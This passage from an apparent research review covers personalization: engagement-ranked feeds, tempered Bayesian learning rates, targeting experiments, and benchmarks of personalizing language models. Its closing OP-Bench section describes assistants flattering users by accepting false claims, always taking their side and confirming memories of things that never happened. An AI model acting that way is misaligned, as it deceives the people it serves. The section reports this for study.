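Language models were not much better than the users at picking the more helpful plan. GPT-4o, which had no information about the individual users, picked it for 58.7% of the math questions and 56.3% of the trivia questions. Its lead over the users' own preferences could easily be due to chance. Six reward models scored between 51% and 60% on math and between 51% and 53% on trivia.

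Part of the reason is that people judged plans by their appearance. They preferred plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. These features partly predicted people's preferences but barely predicted which math plan would help. On one question about a basketball player's scoring, most people chose a plan that first added up the points for the whole season. Only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, while everyone who used the other plan, which calculated the points per game, succeeded. Some flaws also showed up only when people used a plan, such as a step that led to a search with irrelevant results.

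The study measured success on questions with right answers. When someone wants a bedtime story or a birthday message, whether they like the result may be most of what matters. Even in the study, people may have had good reasons to prefer a plan that was pleasant to follow. But if users want to solve a problem, an assistant that learns from their first impressions isn't learning what helps them solve it.

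### Engagement and what people want to see

Social media feeds similarly predict what each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and treat this engagement as a sign of what the user wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's personalized ranking with a simple rule that showed the latest posts first.

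In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. One question was whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like the one they were rating.

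Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the personalized ranking slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and felt a little happier after reading them. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling angrier. Tweets from the personalized feed also made people feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the personalized ranking increased the time people spend on the platform, which is what it was built to do.

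The chronological feed was only partly a generic default, because it depended on whom each person followed. The study therefore compares two ways of using information about a user, one based on deliberate decisions and the other on predicted reactions. It covers only the first ten tweets at one point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The researchers also tried ranking the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person by that person's own ratings. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the personalized one, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the personalized feed. Asking people what they want avoids some of the errors of inferring it from what they do, but a feed based on their answers may not be best for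 them or for public debate.

A follow-up study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests which signals are misleading. The researchers studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Participants tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared (average correlation 0.30). But among the posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that expressed values participants cared about less (correlation −0.15).

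Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to posts because they disagree with them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If it counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wants similar posts, it will show the user more posts that make them angry, which may lead to more angry replies.

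Epstein and colleagues have not tested this feedback loop directly, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 participants. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The same assumption about what a reply means may therefore work tolerably well for some users and badly for others.

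## Does giving the data less weight protect against a wrong model?

An assistant that can't be sure what a click or a reply means can hedge by letting each one count for less. Statisticians do this with a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

The power η is the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. With η = 0, the data have no effect, so the posterior equals the prior and the assistant gives the default. Values between 0 and 1 give the data some weight, but less than Bayes' rule does. As η rises above 1, the posterior concentrates around the parameter value that makes the data most probable.

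In the running example, a reading is as precise as the prior, so after *n* readings the answer moves a fraction η*n*/(1 + η*n*) of the way from 5 to their average. After a single reading of 9, the assistant answers at 7 if η is 1, at 6.3 if η is 1/2 and at 5.4 if η is 0.1. Tempering treats *n* readings as if there were only η*n* of them. Unlike a fixed personalization strength, it has less effect as readings accumulate. With η = 0.1, the weight on the data rises from 9% after one reading to 91% after a hundred.

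### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

The best-known case for tempering is Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). In their simplest experiment, a coin toss determines how the computer generates each data point. On heads, *x* is a random number between −1 and 1, and *y* is noise centered on zero. On tails, *x* and *y* are both exactly zero. The task is to learn how *y* depends on *x*, and the right answer is a flat line at zero.

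The model includes polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and therefore the flat line. Its only error is the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere. With 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian inference produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. It predicted well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at exactly zero, so those points, which lay on the correct line, caused the harm. Tempering with an η of about 0.4 also gave good predictions, with all the points included.

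This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages over many curves. Near *x* = 0, the curves agree, so the average makes a very confident prediction there, and half the data fit it. Elsewhere the curves are wrong, but the confident prediction near *x* = 0 raises the probability of the data by more than these errors lower it. Bayes' rule favors whatever gives the data a high probability, and the blend of bad curves does this better than the flat line, even though its squared error is much larger.

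An assistant could face a similar problem if half of a user's requests were so routine that the default suited them exactly, while the user's wishes in the other half varied for no reason the assistant could observe. If the assistant assumed that the user's wishes varied equally in both halves, it might mistake noise for personal patterns.

In the main experiments, the outcome depended on only 4 of the 50 or 100 available predictors, and again about half the points were exactly zero. With 50 predictors, the squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the lowest achievable until it had seen roughly 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 predictors. When the noise really was constant, the extra predictors did no harm. So a long list of personal cues may do harm only when the model is wrong.

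### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen chose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tried values from 1 down to 1/256 in their main experiments. For each value, SafeBayes goes through the data in order. Before each new data point, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, then measures the average error in predicting the new point with a parameter value drawn at random from that posterior. It adds up these errors for each η and picks the η with the smallest total.

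The random draw is essential because a more conventional Bayesian method would score the blended prediction, which gets an undeservedly high score in this problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried that method, it chose an η close to 1 and did not improve the predictions. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fitting, worked when they scored predictions by squared error but failed when they scored them by the probability of the data.

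SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong. With a correct model, it did only slightly worse in the main experiments, and it did better in one further experiment because the real effects were much smaller than the prior implied.

Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose the data to cause this problem and that it still needs to be tested whether real data cause it too. The problem was smaller when the points at zero had a little noise. It mostly went away when the model assumed a fixed amount of noise well above the best-fitting amount, which has much the same effect as tempering.

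Some theory also supports choosing a small η. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove that under certain conditions there is a critical learning rate below which the tempered posterior converges quickly on the best distribution in the model. Any η below 1 works if the model is correct, but if it is wrong, the critical value depends on how the model differs from the truth, which the developer doesn't know.

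### Other ways to choose η

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes against three other methods:

- The information method sets η so that the data change the prior by as much, on average, as they would if the model were right.
- The bootstrap method matches the width of the posterior to the variation in estimates from a modified bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data.
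- The coverage method adjusts η until 95% intervals computed from resampled data contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

In the simplest case, the model is wrong only about the amount of noise, and the ideal η is the assumed variance divided by the actual variance. The desk-and-phone user's readings have a variance of 9.76, but the assistant assumes 4, so the ideal η is 0.41. Using this η gives the assistant's interval the right width, but the interval is still centered on the wrong value, 6.8.

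Wu and Martin found the same limitation in their simulations. The table shows results from their most severe cases. The first is a linear regression in which the noise depends on one of the predictors. The second is a logistic regression used to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

| Method | η, linear (100 observations) | Coverage, linear (100) | Coverage, logistic (100) | Coverage, logistic (400) |
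|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.54 | 98% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 75% | 29% |
| Information | 0.94 | 80% | 73% | 23% |
| Bootstrap | 2.45 | 38% | 73% | 24% |

In the linear regression, the learning rate η had a large effect on coverage but almost none on accuracy. The mean squared error was 0.07 with all four methods, although their learning rates ranged from 0.54 to 2.45. An assistant that acts only on its best estimate would have done about as well with any of them.

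In the logistic regression, every method failed, and coverage got worse with more data because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Replacing the likelihood helped more than tempering it. Wu and Martin tried a posterior based on how many patients a threshold would misclassify. With 400 patients, the mean squared error fell from about 0.25 to 0.19 or 0.08, depending on how they set η, but with 100 patients the new method was less accurate than the old one. Fitting a model to the decision instead of the data involves the same trade-off.

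A simpler way to choose the learning rate η is to fit the tempered posterior to half the data and test it on the other half. Perrotta (2020), in *Practical Calibration of the Temperature Parameter in Gibbs Posteriors*, found that this worked about as well as SafeBayes and was faster. Another proposal is to simulate data from the fitted model and choose the η that makes the simulated data resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard linear model with bell-curve noise, such a check can't distinguish one learning rate from another. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another rule, but cites Wu and Martin's finding that no single method reliably overcomes severe misspecification.

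### Does η still matter when there are more data?

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that seems to contradict the regression experiment. As data accumulate, tempered posteriors with any η in a fixed range above zero make nearly identical predictions, whether or not the model is correct. In the paper's simulations, this already held at moderate sample sizes.

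Suppose an assistant starts with a uniform prior for the probability that a user prefers the shorter of two answers. If the user picks the shorter one three times out of three, the assistant with η = 1 predicts an 80% chance that the user will pick it again, and with η = 1/2 it predicts 71%. If the user picks it 75 times out of 100, the two predictions are 74.5% and 74.0%.

The proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter value. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, it did so only with a lot of data, so the two results are compatible. Tempering can improve predictions when data are scarce or when the model is flexible enough to keep finding false patterns. Both conditions may apply to assistants, since many users have short histories and an assistant can look for patterns in very many personal details.

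But small samples also make it hard to choose η. When McLatchie and colleagues chose it by cross-validation on small datasets, they mostly got an extreme value that ignored either the data or the prior. A developer would probably do better to choose one η from many users' data than to estimate it separately for each user.

A fixed η can't prevent the harm from a wrong model when the posterior does concentrate, because the posterior still settles on the pseudo-true value. Suppose the assistant's readings overestimate each user's ideal by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With one reading per user, the best η is 0.39. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps η at 0.39 as data accumulate.

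| Readings per user | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 0.39 | Best η | Loss at the best η | Default's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 0.39 | 2.88 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 2.58 | 4 |
| 100 | 6.17 | 5.98 | 0.006 | 2.45 | 4 |

With 100 readings, an η of 0.39 is hardly better than ordinary Bayes, and both do much worse than the default. To keep the protection, the assistant would have to reduce η roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, which would give the data a nearly constant total weight. That amounts to using a fixed personalization strength.

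Tempering also delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it. The assistant that recognizes only two types of user becomes 99.6% sure of one type after a lead of five conversations. With η = 0.1, the same lead makes it only 63% sure, but a lead of 50 makes it 99.6% sure. Since typical leads grow with the square root of the number of conversations, a lead of 50 takes about 100 times as many conversations as a lead of five.

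Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, studied how η changes with the amount of data when an algorithm chooses it. In simulations with a model that left out a relevant variable, SafeBayes kept η roughly constant. A Bayesian form of cross-validation made it fall roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, too fast for the posterior to settle in the usual way. Ray and colleagues also identify a threshold near 1/√*n*. If η falls more slowly than this, the center of the posterior is practically the same as the maximum likelihood estimate. If η falls faster, the prior pulls the center away by more than the sampling error.

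### When the assistant's choices determine what it learns

Tempering may be more useful when an assistant's answers affect what data it gets. An assistant that is sure a user wants level 8 will keep answering near 8, and may never find out that the user would have liked level 3.

Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a program that searches for the highest point of an unknown function by repeatedly choosing where to measure next. If it becomes overconfident early, it keeps measuring near its best result so far. In one illustration, the program with η = 0.1 had found the region around the highest peak by the tenth step, while the versions with η = 0.5 and η = 1 were still stuck in lower regions.

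That is a single example, and Li and Luo show theoretically that very strong tempering doesn't always help. They suggest lowering η when prediction errors are larger than the model predicts and raising it toward 1 when the model's uncertainty becomes more accurate. They have not yet proved a performance guarantee for a search that changes η this way. In an assistant, such a rule would detect only errors that show up in the data used to check the model, so it would miss a bias that affected all of a user's clicks.

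### A safe learning rate for two types of user

An assistant that underreacts to the evidence, so that its belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior, never does worse than one that ignores the evidence. Tempering reduces how far beliefs move, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief lies in this range, because the assistant tempers its own likelihood, which may be wrong.

With two types of user, the condition is easy to work out in log odds, the logarithm of one type's probability divided by the other's. A signal's log likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more often one type produces the signal than the other. Let *T* be the true log likelihood ratio and *M* the assistant's estimate. If the prior is right, then after the signal:

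correct log odds = prior log odds + *T*

tempered log odds = prior log odds + η*M*.

The tempered belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior if η*M* has the same sign as *T* and is no larger in size. If this holds for every signal, the assistant always underreacts and is safe in every decision problem. The learning rate η must therefore be no larger than the smallest value of *T*/*M* across all signals.

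Take the technical term that every expert uses. In reality, 7/9 of novices use it too, but the assistant thinks only 3/5 do. The true ratio is 9/7 and the assistant's is 5/3, so the bound is

η ≤ ln(9/7)/ln(5/3) = 0.251/0.511 ≈ 0.49.

At this value, the assistant's belief that the user is an expert rises from 1/2 to the correct value of 9/16, instead of 5/8. If the user doesn't use the term, the assistant correctly rules out an expert at any positive η. A higher learning rate can still be safe for a particular decision. If the assistant should tailor its response only when the probability of an expert is above 3/5, any η below 0.79 keeps its belief from wrongly exceeding that threshold.

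Tempering works best when the assistant counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a user clicks on ten long answers because they all appeared on the same page, so the ten clicks together carry only as much evidence as one. If one click supports odds of 2 to 1 that the user likes long answers, an assistant that multiplies the odds for all ten clicks, as if they were independent, arrives at 1,024 to 1. Setting η to 1/10 brings the odds back to 2 to 1, which is what the evidence supports.

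The same η would be far too low for evidence that the assistant reads correctly. If the user said something that justified odds of 9 to 1, tempering by 1/10 would raise an even prior to only 55% instead of 90%. A developer who knows which sources are unreliable can avoid this by giving each source its own learning rate.

No positive η is safe in every decision problem if the assistant reads a signal backwards, because *T* and *M* then have opposite signs, or if it draws conclusions from a cue that carries no information, because *T* is then zero. A small η can still prevent harm in a particular decision by keeping the belief from moving far enough to change the response. But if the user repeats the signal often enough, the belief will end up wrong even with a small η.

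Tempering also has a downside when the model is right. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer discuss a formula that economists use to describe how people misjudge evidence. With two equally likely states, it is the same as tempering a correct likelihood, and an assistant that updated this way could do worse with more informative evidence than with less. In Whitmeyer's example of technical terms used loosely or precisely, setting η to 1/2 leads to the same choices, and the same loss, as moving beliefs half as far as they should go.

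### More than two types of user

With three or more types, tempering can do harm even if the likelihood is correct. Suppose equal numbers of users want long, medium and short answers, and that follow-up questions come from 80% of those who want long answers, 40% of those who want medium and 8% of those who want short. The table compares the correct beliefs after each signal with tempered beliefs at η = 1/2.

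| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Follow-up, correct | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Follow-up, tempered | 49.4% | 34.9% | 15.6% |
| No follow-up, correct | 11.6% | 34.9% | 53.5% |
| No follow-up, tempered | 20.5% | 35.5% | 44.0% |

A follow-up question should slightly lower the assistant's probability that a medium answer suits the user, but tempering raises it. Tempering also raises this probability when the user doesn't ask a follow-up question. Correct updating can't raise it in both cases, because the posteriors must average out to the prior.

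Suppose a special format is worth 66 to users in the medium group and −34 to everyone else, while the default is worth 0. The format is worth using only if the probability that a user is in the medium group is above 34%. The tempered assistant uses it for everyone and loses an average of 0.67 per user. An assistant that updated correctly would use it only for users who ask no follow-up question and would gain about 0.5.

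The running example doesn't have this problem because, with bell curves and squared loss, only the center of the posterior matters. Tempering a correct likelihood always leaves that center between the prior's center and the correct posterior's center. But many choices about responses depend on the probability of one group among several, and a developer can't assume that a smaller η is safer for those choices.

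### When the prior is wrong

Tempering moves the assistant's estimate toward its prior, which may be further from the truth than the data are. Suppose the assistant's prior is centered on 8, although users' ideals average 5, and it has one unbiased but noisy reading per user, with a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary Bayesian updating, with a learning rate of η = 1, gives an average loss of 4.25. The loss rises to 6.22 with η = 1/2 and to 13 with η = 0. It is lowest, at 3.06, when η = 3.25, so in this example the assistant should give the data more weight than Bayes' rule recommends.

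Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that with two types of user and two signals, a wrong prior always causes overreaction to one of the signals, even if the assistant understands both perfectly. Lowering η doesn't fix this. If half of users are experts but the assistant believes 70% are, it is above the 3/5 threshold before it sees any evidence. With η = 0, it would give every user the response that skips the basics, and the average payoff would be −5, compared with 0 for the standard response.

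## How have individual predictions fared against one rule for everyone?

Researchers in marketing, public services and medicine have often compared individually targeted decisions with a single rule for everyone. The benchmark should be the best single rule, because replacing a bad default with a good one can bring a large gain without any personalization. Most of these studies measure purchases or responses, such as whether someone subscribes or answers the phone. Only the medical studies at the end of this section ask people what they want.

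### Free trials of software

Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, analyzed an experiment in which a software company randomly assigned 337,724 new users to free trials of 7, 14 or 30 days. The company had been giving everyone 30 days. Seven days was the best single length, raising the share of users who subscribed from 14.63% to 15.44%.

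The researchers then trained seven methods to choose a length for each user based on characteristics such as skill level and job. Because the company had assigned the lengths at random, some users happened to get the length a method would have chosen for them. The subscription rate among these users, suitably weighted, estimates how well the method would have done. The table compares the estimates for the training data with those for users the methods had not seen.

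| Policy | Users given 7 days | Subscription rate, training data | Subscription rate, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 69% | 15.85% | 15.62% |
| XGBoost | 70% | 16.00% | 15.53% |
| Causal forest | 91% | 15.58% | 15.46% |
| 7 days for everyone | 100% | 15.32% | 15.44% |
| Linear regression | 52% | 15.89% | 15.33% |
| Random forest | 44% | 17.42% | 14.82% |

Lasso is a form of regression that shrinks weak effects, often to zero. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees, and causal forests use trees to estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people. Two other methods gave everyone seven days.

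Lasso did best, but it beat giving everyone seven days by only 0.18 percentage points. Changing the default from 30 days to seven had already gained 0.81 points, more than four fifths of the total improvement.

The random forest looked best on the training data but did worst on new users. It departed from the seven-day rule for more than half of them, largely because of chance patterns in the training data. Yet it was more accurate than lasso at predicting who would subscribe. The causal forest rarely departed from the rule and gained almost nothing. *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2021), a later version of the study, lists causal forests in its abstract among the methods that did worse than the rule, but describes a marginal gain in its introduction.

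The later version also explains why some targeting worked. Beginners hardly used the software more with a longer trial, and a long idle stretch before the trial ended made them less likely to subscribe. Experienced users made better use of the extra time. But subscriptions are the company's goal, and many of the users who got a seven-day trial would presumably have preferred thirty days.

### Coupons and prices

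In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) used supermarket records of mayonnaise purchases to decide which households should get a coupon. They estimated that giving everyone a coupon would earn $6.45 in profit per 100 customers, compared with $5.50 if no one got one.

The results depended heavily on the data available about each household. With only basic demographic information, all seven machine-learning methods did worse than giving everyone a coupon, by 9% to 31%. The worst of them did worse than giving no coupons. When Smith and colleagues added more demographic variables and the households' purchase histories, six of the seven did better than giving everyone a coupon, by up to 15%.

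Hierarchical models, which shrink each household's estimate toward the average, gained 13% to 17%. The standard errors were around $0.40, so the order of the best methods could easily be due to chance.

As with the free trials, accurate predictions did not ensure good decisions. The correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its coupons earned was −0.08. The model that predicted purchases best, a random forest with basic demographics, earned 19% less than giving everyone a coupon. A model can predict most purchases correctly by learning who buys mayonnaise, but a seller needs to know whose decision a coupon would change.

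In *Scalable Price Targeting* (2019), Dubé and Misra used one experiment to estimate demand and a second to test individual prices. The best uniform price raised revenue by 65% over the original price, and targeted prices raised it by 82%. Profits were over 10% higher with targeting than with the best uniform price. Nearly 70% of customers paid less than the uniform price, but customers as a group were worse off by less than 1%. According to *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Targeting?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024), the added profit was not clearly outside the margin of error for the best uniform price.

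### Differences that change the decision

As the Tokyo planning example showed, tailoring helps only if differences between people change which option is best for some of them. Shchetkina and Berman call such differences "actionable".

They derive a formula for the largest possible gain from choosing between two options individually. Suppose each option's value varies across people along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the two values have a correlation of ρ, and one option is better by *d* on average. For a given person, the difference between the two options then has a standard deviation of *v* = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The gain over giving everyone the better option is

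*v* φ(*d*/*v*) − *d* [1 − Φ(*d*/*v*)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. This is the average benefit of switching, counting zero for everyone who should not switch.

For example, let σ be 2 and *d* be 1. If the correlation is 0.5, the option that is worse on average is better for 31% of people, and choosing perfectly for each person gains 0.40. If the correlation is 0.875, it is better for only 16%, and the gain falls to 0.08. People vary just as much in both cases, but in the second, those who like one option a lot usually like the other a lot too. Errors in predicting individual responses reduce the gain further.

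Shchetkina and Berman compared five targeting methods using data from two experiments with text messages encouraging flu shots. One tested 22 messages on about 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, and the other tested 19 messages on about 75,000 patients of two health systems. At Walmart, the best single message led to a vaccination rate of 31.2%, and the best targeting method would have raised it to 32.2%, a relative gain of 3%. In the health systems, targeting would have raised the rate from 31.5% to 35.6%, a relative gain of 13%.

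The 13% is the best of five results, which ranged from 3% to 13%. Each vaccination rate in that study has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between the studies still fits the theory. Responses to different messages were more similar in the health systems than at Walmart, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65, which should have made targeting less useful in the health systems. But predicted vaccination rates also varied much more in the health systems, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.07. These figures give a *v* of about 0.16 for the health systems and 0.06 for Walmart.

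In some of Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, adding more messages to choose from reduced the gain from targeting, even with perfect knowledge of each person. A larger set was more likely to include one message that targeting could hardly improve on.

### Who needs help and who benefits from it

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) used an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York to study reminders to renew financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

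The best policy for reminding a college's students to apply gave priority to those with an intermediate chance of applying on their own and put the least likely last. Reminding half of the students this way achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, whereas reminding a random half would achieve 50%. Giving priority to the students least likely to apply did very poorly.

One of the models that worked well assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a 50% chance of applying rises to 57%, but a 5% chance rises only to 6.4%. This simple model did much better than a causal forest, whose estimates of individual effects were noisy. But if reminders cost almost nothing, reminding everyone is still better than reminding half the students, however that half is chosen.

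An assistant could make the same mistake if it gave its longest explanations to the users who seemed most confused, because those users may be the least able to follow them.

### When people change after the model has learned

In *Targeting, Personalization, and Engagement in an Agricultural Advisory Service*, Athey, Cole and colleagues (2026) tried to find the best time to call each farmer. The service makes prerecorded calls with farming advice to over a million farmers in India. In October and November 2021, it called most farmers in a randomly assigned hourly slot, one of 91 across the week, and they answered about 31% of first calls.

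The researchers trained a lasso model on three weeks of these calls to choose a slot for each farmer. From a test on farmers left out of the training data, they predicted a gain of 2.6 percentage points. In the sixth week, the service called 227,386 farmers in the slots the model chose and 587,608 others in random slots. The targeted group answered 31.3% of first calls and the random group 30.9%, so the actual gain was 0.4 points, about 15% of the prediction.

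The test on other farmers had protected against chance patterns in individual records, but those farmers' calls came from the same three weeks. Athey and colleagues conclude that farmers' behavior changed afterwards. Possible reasons include seasonal work, festivals and cricket matches.

To repair the model, the researchers gave recent weeks more weight and used the records of random calls to estimate how the new versions would have done in week six. Athey and colleagues report these estimates:

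| Weight on weeks 1–3, relative to weeks 4–5 | Estimated gain in week 6 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.1 |
| 1/50 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 |

The standard errors are about 0.6 points, so the data don't show exactly how much weight old calls should get. The service did not use these versions. The 2026 version of the study uses transfer learning, which adapts what a model learned in one period to another. This also substantially improved estimated performance in later weeks.

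Random times are an easy benchmark to beat. The targeted policy put 91% of farmers into 12 slots, nearly all in the evening or on weekends. Men answered 34% to 35% of calls in their ten best slots, compared with about 32% overall. Calling everyone at popular hours might therefore have achieved much of the predicted gain without any information about individuals. The service couldn't call everyone at the single best hour because it could call at most 70,000 farmers an hour.

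Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, also found that targeting suffers when conditions change. They trained seven methods on one large field experiment with promotions for new customers, then tested the resulting policies against uniform ones in a second experiment. Methods that explicitly modeled customers' responses made the best use of good data, but they lost their advantage when the data had any of four problems:

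- The mix of customers changed (covariate shift).
- The relation between customers' characteristics and their responses changed (concept shift).
- Grouping the data had removed useful detail.
- Some kinds of cases were much rarer than others.

The better a method was at extracting information from the data, the more it suffered when that information was poor.

### Learning from repeated experiments

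Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, had much better data for targeting. A telecommunications company in the Middle East had run 140 text-message campaigns over 96 weeks, each time sending the offer to a random selection of eligible customers. The researchers could therefore see how the same customers had responded to many different offers. Their hierarchical model estimated each customer's general responsiveness separately from the effects of the campaign's design and timing.

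On data the model had not seen, sending offers only to customers with a positive predicted effect raised revenue and reached far fewer people. The average gain was modest, but some campaigns gained more than 10%. About 80% of the gain came from differences in responsiveness that the customers' recorded characteristics did not explain. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found in their mayonnaise study that purchase histories were much more useful than demographics. In both studies, the successful models used people's own past behavior and shrank uncertain estimates toward the average.

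In the model, customers also became less responsive after repeated offers and recovered only slowly, which gives the company a reason to send fewer. Ebbes and colleagues compared targeting with the company's existing policy and with random selection, but sending every offer to all eligible customers, or to none, could be a stronger benchmark for some campaigns.

### Predicting what patients want

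When patients can't make their own decisions, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and a relative or someone else close to them tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person making them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

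As with the two types of user, the relatives' 68% accuracy beats a uniform rule only if fewer than 68% of patients share the majority's preference. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, for example, predicting refusal for everyone is right more often than the relatives are.

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) reports that predicting the most common choice in each situation was about as accurate as asking the person the patient had chosen to decide for them. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues reported a similar result for an early version of a statistical predictor based on surveys of what people want.

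These studies measure stated preferences, so they bear more directly on what a user wants than the sales studies do. But the situations were hypothetical, and people may choose differently once they are seriously ill. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, although giving someone a treatment they would have refused may be much better or worse than withholding one they would have wanted.

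## What happens when language-model assistants personalize?

Researchers have also tested language models directly, by giving them information about a user and comparing their responses with ones the same models wrote without it. Real users judged the responses in some tests, while others used a second language model, which is cheaper but whose ratings often differ from users' ratings.

### Asking the user first

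An assistant that knows nothing about a new user can ask questions. Li, Bose and colleagues (*PrefDisco*, 2025) tested how well 21 models do this. They took 100 problems from each of ten standard tests of mathematics, logic, science and social reasoning, and paired each one with ten simulated users who had hidden preferences about the explanation. For a medical question, one user might want plain language and reassurance, and another precise terminology.

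Each model answered in three conditions. In the baseline condition, it saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, it could question the simulated user for up to five turns before answering. In the oracle condition, it received the user's full list of preferences. A language model graded how well each answer met each preference, with 5 as the top grade. Li and colleagues then averaged the grades, giving more weight to the preferences that mattered more to the user. To compare models, they rescaled the averages:

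normalized score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline).

A score of 0 means asking questions did not improve the answer, and 100 means the model did as well as if it had known the preferences from the start. Suppose a user gives plain language a weight of 0.7 and worked examples a weight of 0.3. The baseline answer gets a 3 on both, for a weighted average of 3.0, and the oracle answer gets a 4 on both, for an average of 4.0. In the discovery condition, the model asks only about examples and then writes a technical answer full of them, which gets a 2 for plain language and a 5 for examples. The average is 2.9, so the normalized score is −10.

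The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%. Each combination averages over 1,000 conversations, so this doesn't mean that 29% of individual responses got worse. The best combination scored only 40, and only five models beat the baseline on all ten tasks. A very negative score can reflect a small loss. If knowing the preferences would have raised the average only from 3.0 to 3.2, an answer at 2.9 would have scored −50.

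The models asked only 1.42 questions on average (1.48 in another part of the paper). Asking more questions correlated with a better fit to the user (0.445). But when Li and colleagues made models ask two, four or eight questions, the fit improved in social reasoning and worsened in mathematics and science.

Personalization also led to more wrong answers. Accuracy across all tasks was 65.2% in the baseline condition, 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the discovery condition. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, by 12.1% on problems from the AIME, a competition for high-school students, but rose by 5.4% on a test of everyday reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of solution methods, which is a problem when a user needs a different one, such as one that avoids advanced calculus.

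The test used simulated users, and language models chose their preferences. When three people judged which preferences were relevant to a problem, the test's labels matched their majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Memory where it does not belong

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested for over-personalization. They wrote 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people, then compared six models without memory with the same models using four memory systems. The questions test for three failures:

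- Irrelevance means bringing up personal facts that have nothing to do with the request. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and the assistant works in a kitchen.
- Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the assistant keeps returning to the same memories.
- Flattery, or sycophancy, means accepting a user's false claim, always taking the user's side in a moral dispute, or confirming a memory of something that never happened.

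A language model scored irrelevance and flattery. For repetition, Hu and colleagues used a numerical measure of how similar the answers were.

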